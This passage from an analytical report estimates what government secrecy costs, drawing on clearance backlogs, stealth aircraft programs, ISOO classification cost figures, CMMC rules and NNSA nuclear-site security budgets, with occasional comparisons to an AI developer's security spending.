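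Other firms told the commission similar stories. The Joint Security Commission's *Personnel Security* describes 149 engineers who had finished one intelligence contract and were badly needed by their employer on another in the same complex. They already had the necessary clearances, but approving them again took months. Another company had 57 employees in the Washington area who had waited six to nine months for clearances, at a cost of about $2.6 million. That is roughly $45,600 each, or $234 to $351 per working day, so the company seems to have counted them as completely idle while they waited.

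The commission also estimated that clearance delays could cost as much as several billion dollars in 1994. It counted $250 for each day a worker could not do their job beyond a 90-day standard. The Defense Investigative Service averaged 149 days to complete a full background investigation, 84 more than the 65 that customers thought reasonable. At $250 a day, those 84 days would cost $21,000 per worker, so reaching $3 billion would require about 143,000 people who did nothing useful while they waited. The commission noted that workers often received other, less suitable duties, so the estimate is probably closer to an upper limit than to the true loss.

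In 1981 GAO put the cost of the backlog at $980 million a year and proposed spending another $12.5 million on the service to fix it. Even if GAO had overstated the loss tenfold, hiring more investigators would have returned almost eight dollars for each dollar spent. Four years later, a GAO official gave the Senate nearly the same estimate (Gordon 1985, *Security Clearance Delays Cost Defense Dept. $1 Billion a Year*). One reason given at the hearing for the backlog was that 35,000 to 40,000 of the almost 115,000 contractor employees with Top Secret clearances had never needed them.

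Some special access programs paid to avoid the wait for government investigations. One large program hired a private firm that finished investigations in an average of 34 days, compared with the government's 149. The firm's average was shorter partly because it dropped some cases when it found serious problems, and private firms could not have handled the government's full caseload. Still, the program probably raised its security share slightly to avoid a much larger slowdown.

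Some hidden costs come from maintaining cover. One West Coast defense firm regularly had to send staff to a sensitive site near Boston. The program's security plan required that nobody be able to connect the firm with the site, so the staff had to change planes on the way.

The most expensive losses may come from discoveries that programs don't share with one another. The commission found two military services and the Energy Department working on the same technology under three different levels of secrecy. The three managers knew of one another but would not agree on a common standard. When a program is unacknowledged, other researchers may not know it exists, and the government may pay several times for the same invention. The commission judged that unnecessary controls probably cost much less than the loss of the outside research they discouraged. It had no figures for that comparison,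 and they would be hard to produce because they depend on inventions that were never made.

### Lockheed's Skunk Works

The F-117 came from the Skunk Works, a small Lockheed division in California that built secret aircraft. The project to build Have Blue, the pair of experimental planes that preceded the F-117, started in 1975 under lighter rules than special access. In 1976, after an outside radar expert confirmed how well the design worked, the Air Force chief of staff classified the project as "Top Secret—Special Access Required", according to *Skunk Works*, Rich's memoir of running the division.

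Rich took this as a compliment, but his predecessor, Kelly Johnson, told him to have the plane reclassified or drop it. Johnson warned that the rules would raise costs by 25% and reduce efficiency until nobody got any work done: "The restrictions will eat you alive." With a 25% increase, the new rules would account for a fifth of the project's final cost, twice the top of the commission's range for unacknowledged programs. Johnson had decades of experience with secret aircraft, but he made this prediction during an argument.

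The planes' final cost doesn't clearly support him. Before the reclassification, Johnson estimated that the two aircraft would cost $28 million, which Rich says proved almost exactly right. A 25% increase would have brought the bill to $35 million. Perhaps the rules cost less than Johnson feared, or savings elsewhere offset their cost. The government may also have paid for some of the new security itself, including the background investigations. The Skunk Works already had windowless offices, thick walls and steel-lined conference rooms, so comparing the final cost with the estimate can show only what the stricter rules added.

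Rich gives a better idea of how the rules interrupted work. Lockheed had to stamp, index and lock away every paper about the project, and everyone with access to the airplane needed a full investigation. No engineer or shop worker could be alone in a room with a blueprint. When one machinist went to the toilet, his partner had to lock the blueprint up until he came back. If two workers each stepped away for 5% of the day at random times, both would be at the bench only about 90% of the time, compared with 95% for one working alone, so the rule would slow their work by 5%.

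Johnson's own methods had been cheaper. In the 1950s the Skunk Works left security markings off its papers, reasoning that unmarked papers made nobody curious, and kept sensitive ones inside the building. Rich says the division never had a leak or a known loss to espionage, though a spy may have gone undetected.

### Did secrecy make the programs faster?

People inside the stealth programs often praised secrecy for reducing bureaucracy. General Larry Welch, who helped manage the Air Force's side of the F-117 and later became Air Force chief of staff, recalls in Rich's book that only five people at his headquarters had access. He met the Pentagon's head of research once a month to get decisions, and there were no useless meetings. He believed the high classification had cut out the bureaucracy, which "made a tremendous difference". Welch later served on the Joint Security Commission, which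 reported a widespread belief that officials created special access programs partly to limit oversight and speed up development.

Small teams probably explain some of the speed. Lockheed Martin's *Kelly's 14 Rules*, a list of Johnson's management principles, recommends using 10 to 25% as many people as a normal project and restricting outside involvement "in an almost vicious manner". It also calls for few reports and gives the manager nearly complete control. A short access list helps keep a team small, but a company can do that without classifying anything.

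To separate these causes, RAND researchers Smith, Shulman and Leonard (1996) asked in *Application of F-117 Acquisition Strategy to Other Programs in the New Acquisition Environment* whether ordinary programs could copy the F-117's management. They thought few could reproduce all of its circumstances, but they recommended two of its practices for wider use: giving the program office more authority than usual and writing only a few performance requirements into the contract. These practices depend on trust between the government and the contractor but don't require secrecy.

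A secret program can therefore be fast even if its security rules slow it considerably. Suppose that escaping ordinary procurement rules makes a team 30% more productive, and security rules then reduce its output by 20%. The team produces 1.30 × 0.80 = 1.04 times as much as an ordinary program, so an outside observer would conclude that secrecy doesn't slow work. A private AI developer has no Pentagon procurement system to escape, so security rules would probably slow it down with no offsetting gain.

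The B-2 took longer to develop. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Black Bomber Blues* reports that Northrop won the contract in November 1981 and originally proposed a first flight in December 1986. The plane first flew in July 1989, 31 months late. The Air Force had added a year to the production schedule as a precaution, and Northrop had to redesign the wing for low-level flight, so there is no good reason to blame most of the delay on security.

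Secrecy seems to have hurt the B-2 more politically. The Los Angeles Times' *Led to Sticker Shock* reports that the Air Force tried and failed to declassify the bomber's budget about five years before its first flight. In December 1988, officials finally released a cost estimate of $516 million per plane, and some critics argued that years of silence had made the shock worse. House Armed Services Committee leaders had said in 1986 that the government could declassify 70% of special access funding without harming national security. The Los Angeles Times' *Debut of Secret Plane* concluded that the Air Force probably showed the bomber in public because continuing to hide it would have cost so much.

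Critics go further about the A-12, arguing that secrecy helped cause its failure. The plane was overweight, late and over budget when Defense Secretary Dick Cheney canceled it. Some critics say the short access list kept bad news from officials who could have acted on it, and the poor inspection record of special access contractors makes this plausible. But lawmakers had some information about the program. Maroni, who calls the plane by its earlier name, the Advanced Tactical Aircraft, reports that a law for 1988 and 1989 required regular cost reports on it. By October 1989 any member of Congress could ask to see its data, and GAO was examining the program. Some congressional staff argued that secret programs got closer attention than others. The A-12's managers had also agreed to develop a difficult new aircraft for a fixed price, which might have ruined an open program as well.

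The wider record is mixed. Maroni concludes that higher classification neither guarantees good management nor encourages waste. CSBA's *Classified Funding in the FY 2010 Defense Budget Request* counts the F-117, the B-2 and the early Corona spy satellites among the successes of secret programs. It contrasts them with the Future Imagery Architecture, a later satellite program that the government partly canceled in 2005 at a reported loss of $4 billion. Nobody has a list of all the secret programs with their costs and delays, so one can't tell from a few famous aircraft whether secrecy usually helps.

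The A-12's two builders had a different complaint about secrecy. Neither had built the F-117 or the B-2, and they argued in court that the government had withheld what it learned about stealth from those programs. If they were right, compartmentalization forced them to repeat expensive research and may be why the Navy never got its plane. The courts would not try the claim because a trial would have exposed military secrets, and in 2011 the Supreme Court left it unresolved for the same reason.

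## The US classification system and its contractors

Special access programs are a small part of a system in which dozens of US agencies and thousands of companies hold Secret and Top Secret information. ISOO, the office that oversees this system, published an estimate of the system's cost every year from fiscal 1995 to fiscal 2017. It gave dollar totals for the whole government, whereas the Joint Security Commission had given ranges for types of program.

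### The yearly estimates

| Fiscal year | Government ($ billion) | Industry ($ billion) | Total ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 2.70 | 2.90 | 5.60 |
| 2000 | 4.27 | 0.96 | 5.23 |
| 2007 | 8.65 | 1.26 | 9.91 |
| 2012 | 9.77 | 1.19 | 10.96 |
| 2013 | 11.63 | 1.07 | 12.70 |
| 2014 | 14.98 | 1.13 | 16.11 |
| 2015 | 16.17 | 1.27 | 17.44 |
| 2016 | 16.89 | 1.27 | 18.16 |
| 2017 | 18.39 | 1.49 | 19.88 |

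The government's security costs rose almost sevenfold in 22 years, while consumer prices rose by about 60%. The increase was partly real and partly the result of changes in which agencies reported costs and how they counted them.

The National Archives' *Information Security Oversight Office Releases its Annual Report to the President* (2014) reports that the 2013 total was the first to include the main intelligence agencies. ISOO's director had said that including them would add "less than 20 percent", according to the Benton Institute's *Cost to Protect U.S. Secrets Doubles to Over $11 Billion*. The government figure rose by 19% in 2013, so their inclusion could account for the whole increase.

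The cost of protecting and maintaining classified computer systems accounts for some 95% of the next year's jump of $3.35 billion. The Information Security Oversight Office's *2013 Report to the President* (2014) puts that cost at $4.40 billion, and the office's figures for 2015 imply that it reached about $7.57 billion in 2014. Agencies may well have spent more on their networks after Edward Snowden leaked National Security Agency files in 2013. But when the computer figure rose again in 2015, the office listed better reporting among the reasons.

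Agencies also seem to have moved costs between categories. Between 2015 and 2016, reported spending on computer systems fell by about $1.7 billion, or a fifth, while spending on security management, oversight and planning rose by about $1.8 billion, or 70%. Actual spending is unlikely to have shifted that much in one year, so the total is more trustworthy than its parts. The total still contains errors. ISOO's 2013 report gives about $10.17 billion for 2010, while its 2015 report gives $10.71 billion, apparently because two digits were swapped.

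### What agencies counted

According to the Information Security Oversight Office's *2017 Report to the President*, the government spent $18.39 billion on its classification system. Security for classified computer systems cost $6.59 billion, or 36% of the total. Security management, oversight and planning cost $5.45 billion, physical security such as guards and alarms cost $2.63 billion, and personnel security, mainly vetting, cost $2.14 billion. The remaining $1.6 billion or so paid for training, declassification, searches for listening devices and a few smaller activities.

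The CIA's *Agency Security Classification Costs Estimates* (2021), a declassified copy of the reporting form, gives the rules agencies followed in fiscal 2014. Agencies were to leave out counterintelligence (work against foreign spies and saboteurs) and any protection of people or property not specifically related to classified information. They counted an employee or a piece of equipment only if it spent at least 51% of its time on classification-related work. If ten engineers each spent a fifth of the year marking and locking up documents, the agency would count none of their two person-years of work.

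An older study by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a government-funded research center, suggests how much the 51% rule leaves out. According to GAO, the study estimated that in 1991 the Defense Department's full-time staff spent about 5,000 person-years managing and administering security, at a cost of $212 million. Part-time and collateral duties took another 13,000 person-years and cost $462 million. If each part-timer spent 5% of the year on security, there were 260,000 of them. Under the later rule, agencies would have left out most of the $462 million, which was more than two-thirds of the total cost of this work.

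The exclusion of general protection matters even more. The institute found that the Defense Department alone spent $3.1 billion on physical security in 1991, while ISOO's 1995 figure for the whole government was $175 million. An AI developer's guard budget is therefore not comparable with ISOO's figure.

GAO also describes a rare attempt to measure what secrecy adds to an organization's costs. The Defense Mapping Agency estimated what it would save if the material it received were less strictly classified. Moving its most tightly controlled intelligence material down to Secret would save $5.5 million and 48 person-years, and making the material unclassified would save $6.2 million and 68 person-years. Ordinary secrecy therefore accounted for only $0.7 million and 20 person-years, while the stricter controls cost nearly eight times as much money. Most of the money went to a separate computer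 system for the controlled material. These results were preliminary and came from one agency, but they measure extra spending directly, unlike ISOO's totals.

### Industry's share

The figures for contractors' costs rest on much less data. The Defense Security Service, the Pentagon office that supervised contractors, sampled volunteer companies from four groups of facilities, sorted by the complexity of their security requirements. Grouping reduces the risk that a few heavily guarded plants will distort the result, but volunteers may still differ from other firms. ISOO published no breakdown by category because companies keep their accounts differently from the government.

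The industry figure fell from $2.60 billion in 1996 to $0.69 billion in 1997, while the government's rose by 28%. Contractors cannot plausibly have cut three-quarters of their security in a year, so a change of method more likely caused the drop. The 2017 estimate of $1.49 billion is also low for an industry of this size. It is less than 0.5% of the roughly $320 billion the Defense Department committed to contracts that year. If a third of that money went to classified work, the estimate would be 1.4% of spending on classified contracts, near the lower end of the commission's range for acknowledged programs.

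### The end of the series

In September 2018 ISOO's director, Mark Bradley, suspended the cost form. His *Reporting Waiver Granted for Fiscal Year (FY) 2018 Statistics* (2018) calls this the first step in a multiyear reform of the data. ISOO had already complained that it could not audit or reconstruct what agencies sent. ISOO waived the form again for 2020, and its *2021 Annual Report to The President* (2022) calls the cost information of earlier years "neither accurate nor reliable".

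A new questionnaire asks agencies for only a few items, and their answers have been erratic. They reported spending $1.5 billion on clearance investigations in 2021, $714 million in 2022, about $300 million in 2023 and $983 million in 2024. In its *2022 Annual Report to the President* (2023), the Information Security Oversight Office judged that agencies had more likely counted differently than halved their spending. Its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) still gives no total, so the 2017 estimate remains the most recent.

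### A share of defense spending

The US government spent about $599 billion on national defense in fiscal 2017, by the White House budget office's definition. This includes the Defense Department, nuclear weapons work at the Energy Department and most intelligence spending. Dividing the cost of classification by that total gives

$19.88 billion ÷ $599 billion = 3.3%.

The government has disclosed the budgets of the national and military intelligence programs every year since 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Spending Trends* (2023). These budgets totaled about $73 billion in 2017. Adding them to the denominator would lower the share to 3.0% but count most of that money twice.

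The 3.3% average may not be close to any actual program's security share. The denominator includes fuel, food and the pay of soldiers who seldom see a secret document. The numerator includes civilian agencies, such as the State Department, whose budgets are outside national defense. Shares could also vary widely between programs. If a tenth of the spending went to programs with a 10% security share, the other nine-tenths would need to average only 2.6% for the overall share to be 3.3%.

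The intelligence agencies allow a closer comparison because secrets are central to nearly everything they do. ClearanceJobs reports that six of them, including the CIA and the National Security Agency, accounted for $2.38 billion of the 2016 costs. That was 4.5% of that year's $53 billion budget for the national intelligence program, which pays for most of their work. Adding the military intelligence program brings the budget to about $71 billion and the share to 3.4%. Neither budget matches the six agencies exactly, but agencies that expect the best foreign spies to target them still reported spending only a few percent of their budgets on protecting secrets, excluding counterintelligence.

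### Waiting for clearances

Clearance delays were still holding up contractors more than two decades after the commission's report. In 2017 a committee of officials and contractors told ISOO that the backlog of investigations was so large that companies could not meet the terms of classified contracts. Members said that contracts had been stopped and that too few people had the right clearances.

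The backlog of investigations had grown since 2014, when the government dropped the private firm that did much of its investigating. It peaked at about 725,000 cases in the spring of 2018. Fewer people than that were kept from working. In March 2018, when the backlog was about 710,000, the head of the government's investigations bureau told the Senate that about 337,000 cases were first investigations for a clearance. Another 209,000 were periodic checks on people who were already cleared and could usually keep working. Most of the rest were simple record checks or investigations for purposes other than a clearance.

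The size of the backlog is a poor measure of the loss, because many of the 337,000 people in it had temporary clearances or other work to do. If 10% were idle at any time, and each cost an employer $100,000 a year, the annual loss would be 33,700 person-years, or about $3.4 billion. That is well above the $2.14 billion that agencies reported for all personnel security in 2017. If 1% were idle, the loss would be about $340 million a year.

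Much of the delay was avoidable. By early 2020 the government had cut the backlog to about 200,000 cases. It has since replaced most periodic checks with continuous vetting, in which computers search official records for warning signs, such as arrests, throughout a person's employment. In late 2024, first-time applicants still waited about eight months for a decision on a Top Secret clearance. An employer can plan around a predictable wait by applying early and hiring spare staff, which avoids some of the delay but increases spending, but it can't do much when a project needs a specialist at short notice.

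### What the Pentagon's cybersecurity rules cost

Contractors also hold much sensitive information that is not classified, such as technical drawings of weapon parts. The government calls it controlled unclassified information. In 2015 the Defense Department began writing into its contracts a standard with 110 security requirements for computers that hold this information. Companies largely vouched for their own compliance, and Pentagon auditors reported in 2019 that contractors did not consistently follow the standard.

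The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Pentagon's system for checking that contractors meet its security requirements. Level 1 covers basic contract information and has 15 requirements. Level 2 applies all 110 requirements. Level 3 adds 24 more to defend against well-funded hackers who stay in a network for months, and the government does the assessment itself. In its October 2024 rule, the Defense Department estimated the costs for one company as follows.

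| Level | Smaller company | Larger company |
|---|---|---|
| Level 1, self-assessed | About $6,000 a year | About $4,000 a year |
| Level 2, self-assessed | About $37,000 per three years | About $49,000 per three years |
| Level 2, outside assessor | About $105,000 per three years | About $118,000 per three years |
| Level 3, added protection | $2.7 million, then $490,000 a year | $21.1 million, then $4.1 million a year |

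The estimated cost rises sharply at Level 3 partly because the Pentagon counted more kinds of spending there. At Levels 1 and 2 it counted only the cost of proving compliance, reasoning that existing contracts already required the protection itself. A company that had never met the 110 requirements must also pay for new equipment, software and staff, and small firms complained that the published figures were far below what they would spend. The Level 3 requirements are new, so the estimate includes the cost of meeting them. This is in addition to whatever the company spent to reach Level 2.

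The share of revenue a company spends on CMMC depends as much on its size as on the level it needs. A company with $1 million in revenue would pay 3.5% of it each year for outside certification at Level 2, while one with $20 million would pay less than 0.2%. At Level 3, a company with $10 million in revenue would spend an average of $1.4 million a year over the first three years, or 14% of revenue, while one with $1 billion would spend about $11 million a year, or 1.1%. The Pentagon expected fewer than 1% of the companies covered by CMMC to need Level 3. These are forecasts made before anyone had been through the process, and they include no estimate of how much the extra controls would slow engineers down.

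CMMC began to appear in new contracts on 10 November 2025. The first year relied mainly on self-assessment. Outside certification is scheduled to begin at Level 2 on 10 November 2026 and at Level 3 a year later, with full application from November 2028.

### Duplicated rules and stolen designs

Contractors object to the number of different sets of rules as well as the cost. In its report for 2015, ISOO acknowledged that agencies set different requirements and gave conflicting guidance for the same information. Agencies had proposed more than 2,200 categories and subcategories of controlled unclassified information before ISOO merged them into a common list. ISOO also promised a single government-wide contract clause to replace the competing ones.

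In August 2025 that clause was still under review. Only half of the agencies had finished their policies for handling controlled unclassified information by the end of fiscal 2024, and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence did not expect to finish until the end of 2029. ISOO blamed much of the continuing risk in the clearance system on agencies' inability to share records of who was eligible for access. Twenty-three years earlier, the commission had described cleared employees waiting for another agency to approve them again.

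The government replies that weak security at suppliers has caused heavy losses. The *Washington Post* reported in June 2018 that Chinese government hackers had taken 614 gigabytes of data from a Navy contractor early that year, including plans for a supersonic anti-ship missile that submarines could launch. The data was highly sensitive, but the contractor kept it on an unclassified network. The Pentagon has also cited a White House estimate that malicious cyber activity cost the US economy between $57 billion and $109 billion in 2016. That range covers every industry and many kinds of attack, so it is a poor measure of what CMMC could save. The Navy theft is better evidence, because a state targeted a supplier that held valuable designs under weaker protection than classified work would have had.

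The theft justifies a demanding standard, but not several incompatible ones. A contractor that documents the same firewall in three formats for three agencies pays for the paperwork three times without becoming more secure. ISOO's $1.49 billion figure for industry covers only classified information, so it leaves out what contractors spent to protect unclassified networks like the one the hackers entered.

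## US nuclear weapons laboratories and plants

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), part of the US Department of Energy, designs, builds and maintains the country's nuclear warheads. Its contractors employ about 60,000 people, mostly at eight sites, including the laboratory at Los Alamos that grew out of the Manhattan Project. The sites hold secrets as well as plutonium and highly enriched uranium that a terrorist could use in a bomb. NNSA lists security separately in its budget, so the share it spends on security is easier to calculate than for most secret programs.

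### The security budget

NNSA's main security program, Defense Nuclear Security, pays for guards, alarms, vetting and keeping track of nuclear material. Cybersecurity has its own budget line. The table shows both as shares of the totals in the Department of Energy's *National Nuclear Security Administration Overview FY 2027 Congressional Justification*.

| Fiscal year and budget line | $ million | Share of weapons spending | Share of all NNSA spending |
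|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, Defense Nuclear Security | 1,245.4 | 6.1% | 4.9% |
| 2026, cybersecurity | 356.6 | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| 2026, both | 1,602.0 | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| 2027 request, Defense Nuclear Security | 1,305.8 | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| 2027 request, cybersecurity | 449.6 | 1.6% | 1.4% |
| 2027 request, both | 1,755.4 | 6.4% | 5.4% |

Security's share of spending is better measured against the weapons budget, $20.4 billion in 2026 and $27.4 billion in the 2027 request, because both security lines belong to that account. The wider NNSA totals, $25.4 billion and $32.8 billion, also cover reactors for Navy ships and work against the spread of nuclear weapons.

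Security's share falls from 7.9% to 6.4% because NNSA asked for 10% more for security but 35% more for weapons work as a whole, with the largest increase going to new factories and equipment. The fall therefore doesn't mean that NNSA plans to protect its sites less. A half-built plutonium factory adds to total spending before it holds any plutonium to guard. An AI developer's security share would fall for the same reason while it was building data centers. A 2025 law also gave NNSA an extra $3.9 billion, most of which it planned to commit in 2026. Adding the full $3.9 billion to the 2026 total lowers that year's share to 6.6%, which leaves almost no decline.

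Congress may not approve the 2027 request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) FY2027 Budget and Policy Issues* (2026), a House committee's bill would give NNSA $27.07 billion, 17% less than the agency requested. If Congress made that cut without reducing security funding, security would make up 6.5% of NNSA's budget instead of 5.4%.

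Some costs are hard to label as either security or ordinary operations. NNSA spends $449 million a year on moving warheads and nuclear material in special trucks with armed federal agents. Any manufacturer has to pay for shipping, but most don't need armed agents. Counting all of this as security raises security's share of 2026 weapons spending to 10.1%. Adding the rest of the information technology budget, which includes the classified networks, raises it to 11.7%. Even the narrowest count is well above the 1 to 3% that the Joint Security Commission reported for acknowledged classified programs.

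### Before and after September 2001

NNSA's sites were expensive to protect long before the attacks of September 2001. Barker (1991), in *FY1992 Budget Request*, put the Energy Department's total security cost at $1.0 billion for 1991, including $846 million for the part of the department that made weapons. That $846 million was 7.3% of the government's atomic defense budget of about $11.6 billion. The budget also paid for naval reactors and for cleaning up old sites, so security took a larger share of spending on weapons work alone. For 1992, Barker, who ran the department's security office, requested $158.6 million for his own programs, while the department as a whole expected to spend $1.1 billion on security, about 86% of it outside his office's budget.

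The government's fiscal 2002 budget request, which predated the September 11 attacks, included $5.3 billion for weapons, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament group. About $450 million of that, or 8.5%, was for security, including cybersecurity. After the attacks the energy secretary urgently asked for more, and in July 2002 Congress approved $235 million, which the president had not requested, for securing nuclear weapons and materials. By 2005 security took about $750 million, or 11%, of a $6.6 billion weapons budget.

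The share then fell because spending on weapons grew faster. In 2026 it was 7.9%, below its level before the attacks, even though security spending had nearly doubled after inflation. The share spent on secure transport hardly changed. The Department of Energy's *FY 2002 Congressional Request* asked for $121.8 million, or 2.3% of weapons spending, compared with 2.2% in 2026. Budget categories have shifted, so differences of about a percentage point mean little.

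### Guards, walls and the design basis threat

Guards are the largest security expense. The Department of Energy's *Weapons Activities FY 2027 Congressional Justification* reports more than 2,200 armed officers protecting over 6,000 buildings. They cost $666 million in 2026, or 53% of the Defense Nuclear Security budget. Sensors, cameras, barriers and defenses against drones accounted for another 19%. The rest paid for planning, vetting, information security, and measuring and counting nuclear material so that an insider can't remove it unnoticed.

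Each officer costs roughly $300,000 a year, including training, weapons and vehicles. Staffing one guard post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year. If an officer works 1,800 hours a year, each post needs almost five officers and costs about $1.5 million a year. The whole force can therefore fill only about 450 posts at a time.

Security's share of spending varies a great deal between sites, depending largely on what they hold.

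| Site | Main work | Defense Nuclear Security, 2026 ($ million) | Share of site's weapons budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nevada | Underground experiments | 141.9 | 20.6% |
| Pantex, Texas | Assembling warheads | 180.2 | 15.4% |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Tritium, future plutonium parts | 131.1 | 7.3% |
| Livermore, California | Weapons design | 100.6 | 4.4% |
| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Weapons design, plutonium parts | 156.3 | 3.6% |
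| Sandia, New Mexico and California | Engineering | 95.2 | 3.5% |
| Kansas City, Missouri | Non-nuclear parts | 39.8 | 2.6% |

Kansas City has a larger weapons budget than Pantex and makes secret parts for the same warheads, but it spends less than a quarter as much on physical and personnel security. Most of the difference probably comes from Pantex's need to guard complete warheads and nuclear material. Los Alamos spends almost as much on security as Pantex, but this is a smaller share of its budget because its total budget is nearly four times as large. Savannah River's security budget rose from $9.9 million in 2025 to $131.1 million in 2026. NNSA had recently taken over the site from the department's cleanup office, so much of the increase was probably a transfer of existing costs.

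The design basis threat is the official, secret description of the attackers that a site must be able to defeat. A tougher version might assume more attackers, better weapons or help from an insider. A site then needs more guards on duty, or barriers that delay the attackers until enough guards arrive. It can also move its material into fewer, stronger buildings. Ten extra guard posts, at $1.5 million each, cost about $15 million a year. In 2025 NNSA spent $54 million on a project to shrink the high-security area at Y-12, its uranium plant in Tennessee. If such a project removed the need for ten posts, the savings would cover that year's spending in less than four years.

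Having to defend against a stronger threat can also make a building unusable for its original purpose. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) describes Technical Area 18, where scientists studied nuclear chain reactions. Its location made it hard to defend, and in 2003 the Energy Department decided that fixing this would cost too much and that the most dangerous material should leave by 2008. The threat that sites had to defend against was revised in September 2004, which moved the deadline up to September 2005. Staff who normally supported experiments and trained emergency teams had to pack up nuclear material instead. No other Energy Department site could do the same experiments, so scientists had to forgo some of them while NNSA built a replacement in Nevada.

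### The reforms after 1999

In 1999 a congressional committee concluded that China had stolen information about several American warheads. Investigators suspected Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwanese-born scientist at Los Alamos, and the laboratory fired him in March. He later spent nine months in jail, mostly in solitary confinement, before prosecutors dropped 58 of 59 charges. He pleaded guilty to mishandling secret information and was never convicted of spying.

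In response, the energy secretary, Bill Richardson, stopped work on classified computers at the three weapons laboratories for about two weeks in April 1999. The department introduced lie-detector tests for employees with access to the most sensitive secrets. Congress restricted visits by scientists from countries such as China and Russia, and created NNSA to take charge of the weapons sites.

There is good evidence that these measures and the investigations hurt morale. Howard Baker and Lee Hamilton, two former members of Congress, investigated a second Los Alamos incident, in 2000, in which two classified hard drives disappeared and then turned up behind a copying machine. They reported that the Lee case, the hard drive incident and the harsh official response had devastated morale and productivity. Two years later a commission under John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary, warned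 that the department's security policies could harm both its science and its security. Neither group measured how much less work the laboratories did.

Recruitment suffered most among Asian Americans. Two academic associations urged Asian American scientists not to take jobs at the laboratories, and the *New York Times* reported in July 2000 that many were avoiding them. In 2001 guards at the Energy Department asked a congressman three times whether he was an American. They refused to accept his congressional identification or that of an Asian American aide, according to a House committee text published by the Federation of American Scientists. The committee ordered a review of citizenship checks at the department's sites. The laboratories were also competing with a booming technology industry, so some of the scientists they failed to hire might have taken other jobs anyway.

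There is less evidence about the effects on research and foreign collaboration. A 2001 report to the managers of Los Alamos found that employees thought excessive safety, security and environmental rules hindered their science, but it does not isolate the effect of the new security rules. Foreign visits had been common before the scandal, and in 1991 Barker called them integral to science while arguing for tighter control. Restricting them must have prevented some joint work, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

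The time lost to lie-detector tests is easier to estimate. In 2003 the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included ten spies. A test strict enough to catch eight of the spies would also flag about 1,600 innocent people, while one lenient enough to flag only about 40 innocent people would miss eight spies. If each innocent person lost a month of work while investigators cleared them, the workforce would lose about 133 person-years under the strict test, or 1.3% of its annual output. The Department of Energy later narrowed its testing program.

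### The 2004 shutdown of Los Alamos

On 7 July 2004 staff at Los Alamos reported two classified computer disks missing. A week later a laser partially blinded an undergraduate who was not wearing eye protection. On 16 July the director suspended all work except activities that he and NNSA considered critical. He was also worried about a longer-term decline, because the laboratory had recorded 98 safety, security and environmental incidents in the previous year, up from 81 in fiscal 2002.

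Managers sorted the laboratory's work into 384 activities and restarted the least dangerous first.

| Risk | Number of activities | When they could resume normally |
|---|---|---|
| Low, such as office work | 341 | 75% by 31 July, all by 18 August 2004 |
| Moderate, such as light laboratory work | 25 | 83% by 25 October, all by 16 December 2004 |
| High, such as work with nuclear material or classified disks | 18 | 21% by 25 October 2004, 78% by 3 February 2005, all by 27 May 2005 |

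The shutdown therefore formally lasted more than ten months, but most activities stopped for only about a month or less. This is also why estimates of its cost differ so much. The laboratory put it at $121 million, and NNSA calculated an upper limit of $370 million.

GAO explains the difference with a hypothetical unit whose staff cost $10,000 a day and spend 40% of their time on low-risk work, 50% on moderate-risk work and 10% on high-risk work. The laboratory would count $6,000 a day as lost once the low-risk work resumed, and $1,000 a day after the moderate-risk work resumed. NNSA would count the full $10,000 until all work had resumed. NNSA also included the cost of administration and other support for suspended work. If the laboratory had included those costs, its figure would have been about $155 million.

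Los Alamos cost about $2 billion a year to run, so the estimates amount to 6% to 18.5% of its annual operating cost. NNSA's figure certainly overstates the loss, because most people had gone back to work long before their units fully reopened. The laboratory's figure could be too low, since it leaves out much of the time staff spent on safety reviews. Neither can be exact because the laboratory had not recorded how employees spent their time. Reconstructing those records from October 2004 would have taken about 16,000 hours and cost $1.6 million, and NNSA dropped the idea.

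The shutdown delayed many programs:

- The design review for a refurbished Navy warhead finished three months late.
- A large X-ray machine for testing weapon designs fell six months behind.
- Sandia, which depended on Los Alamos for a component, could not make 300 neutron generators costing $75,000 each, or $22.5 million of production.
- Delays to a planned plant for dismantling plutonium weapon parts cost $14 million.
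- Los Alamos canceled a training course for international nuclear inspectors and flew visiting researchers home from its magnet laboratory.

By the end of September 2005, almost all the programs had caught up after the security shutdown, and the weapons program had changed only one major delivery date. To catch up, staff worked overtime, dropped some less important tests, and left themselves less time to analyze results and to fix a design if a test went badly.

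Exceptions to the shutdown prevented much worse delays. For example, managers let the laboratory ship a test assembly of nuclear fuel to France. Officials said that holding it back would have delayed a project by several years and added $1 billion to its cost, far more than the highest estimate of what the whole shutdown cost.

The two missing disks had never existed. Somebody had created inventory numbers for disks that were never made, and employees later falsified records to hide the mistake. AP's *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly* reports that the laboratory admitted it might have solved the mystery quickly if employees had not falsified the records.

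### How much of the shutdown was about security?

The cost estimates combine security with safety, and nobody at Los Alamos could separate the two. Costs at other sites allow a partial comparison. On 23 July 2004 the Energy Department told all its facilities to stop using classified disks and similar media until they had counted and secured them. Almost all resumed within six weeks, and they reported a combined cost of $13.2 million. Livermore reported $4.7 million and Sandia $2.6 million. Each had annual operating costs of more than $1.5 billion, so the pause cost them at most about 0.3% and 0.2% of a year's spending, respectively.

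If the disk problem had cost Los Alamos as much as it cost Livermore, security would account for only about 4% of Los Alamos's $121 million estimate. The true share was probably higher. Los Alamos did not reopen its last disk library until late January 2005, and the other sites seem to have reported mostly the cost of counting disks and training people rather than the value of delayed work. Security clearly caused some delays. The Pantex plant, for example, waited three to six months for safety analyses of two weapons, mainly because the laboratories exchanged the data on classified disks. But most of the serious incidents before the shutdown were injuries, chemical exposures and electrical accidents, and dangerous experiments would have needed a safety review even if every disk had been accounted for.

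The laboratory fixed the underlying problem by keeping fewer classified disks and similar items, which let it improve security and spend less time on it. It had more than 80,000 of them in late 2003. By March 2005 it had moved information to secure networks, destroyed what it didn't need, and put the remaining 20,000 items in 20 guarded libraries. Specialists counted the items every day until NNSA allowed weekly counts in February 2005. Weekly counts of 20,000 items mean about 1 million checks a year, compared with 29 million for daily counts of 80,000.

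### The break-in at Y-12

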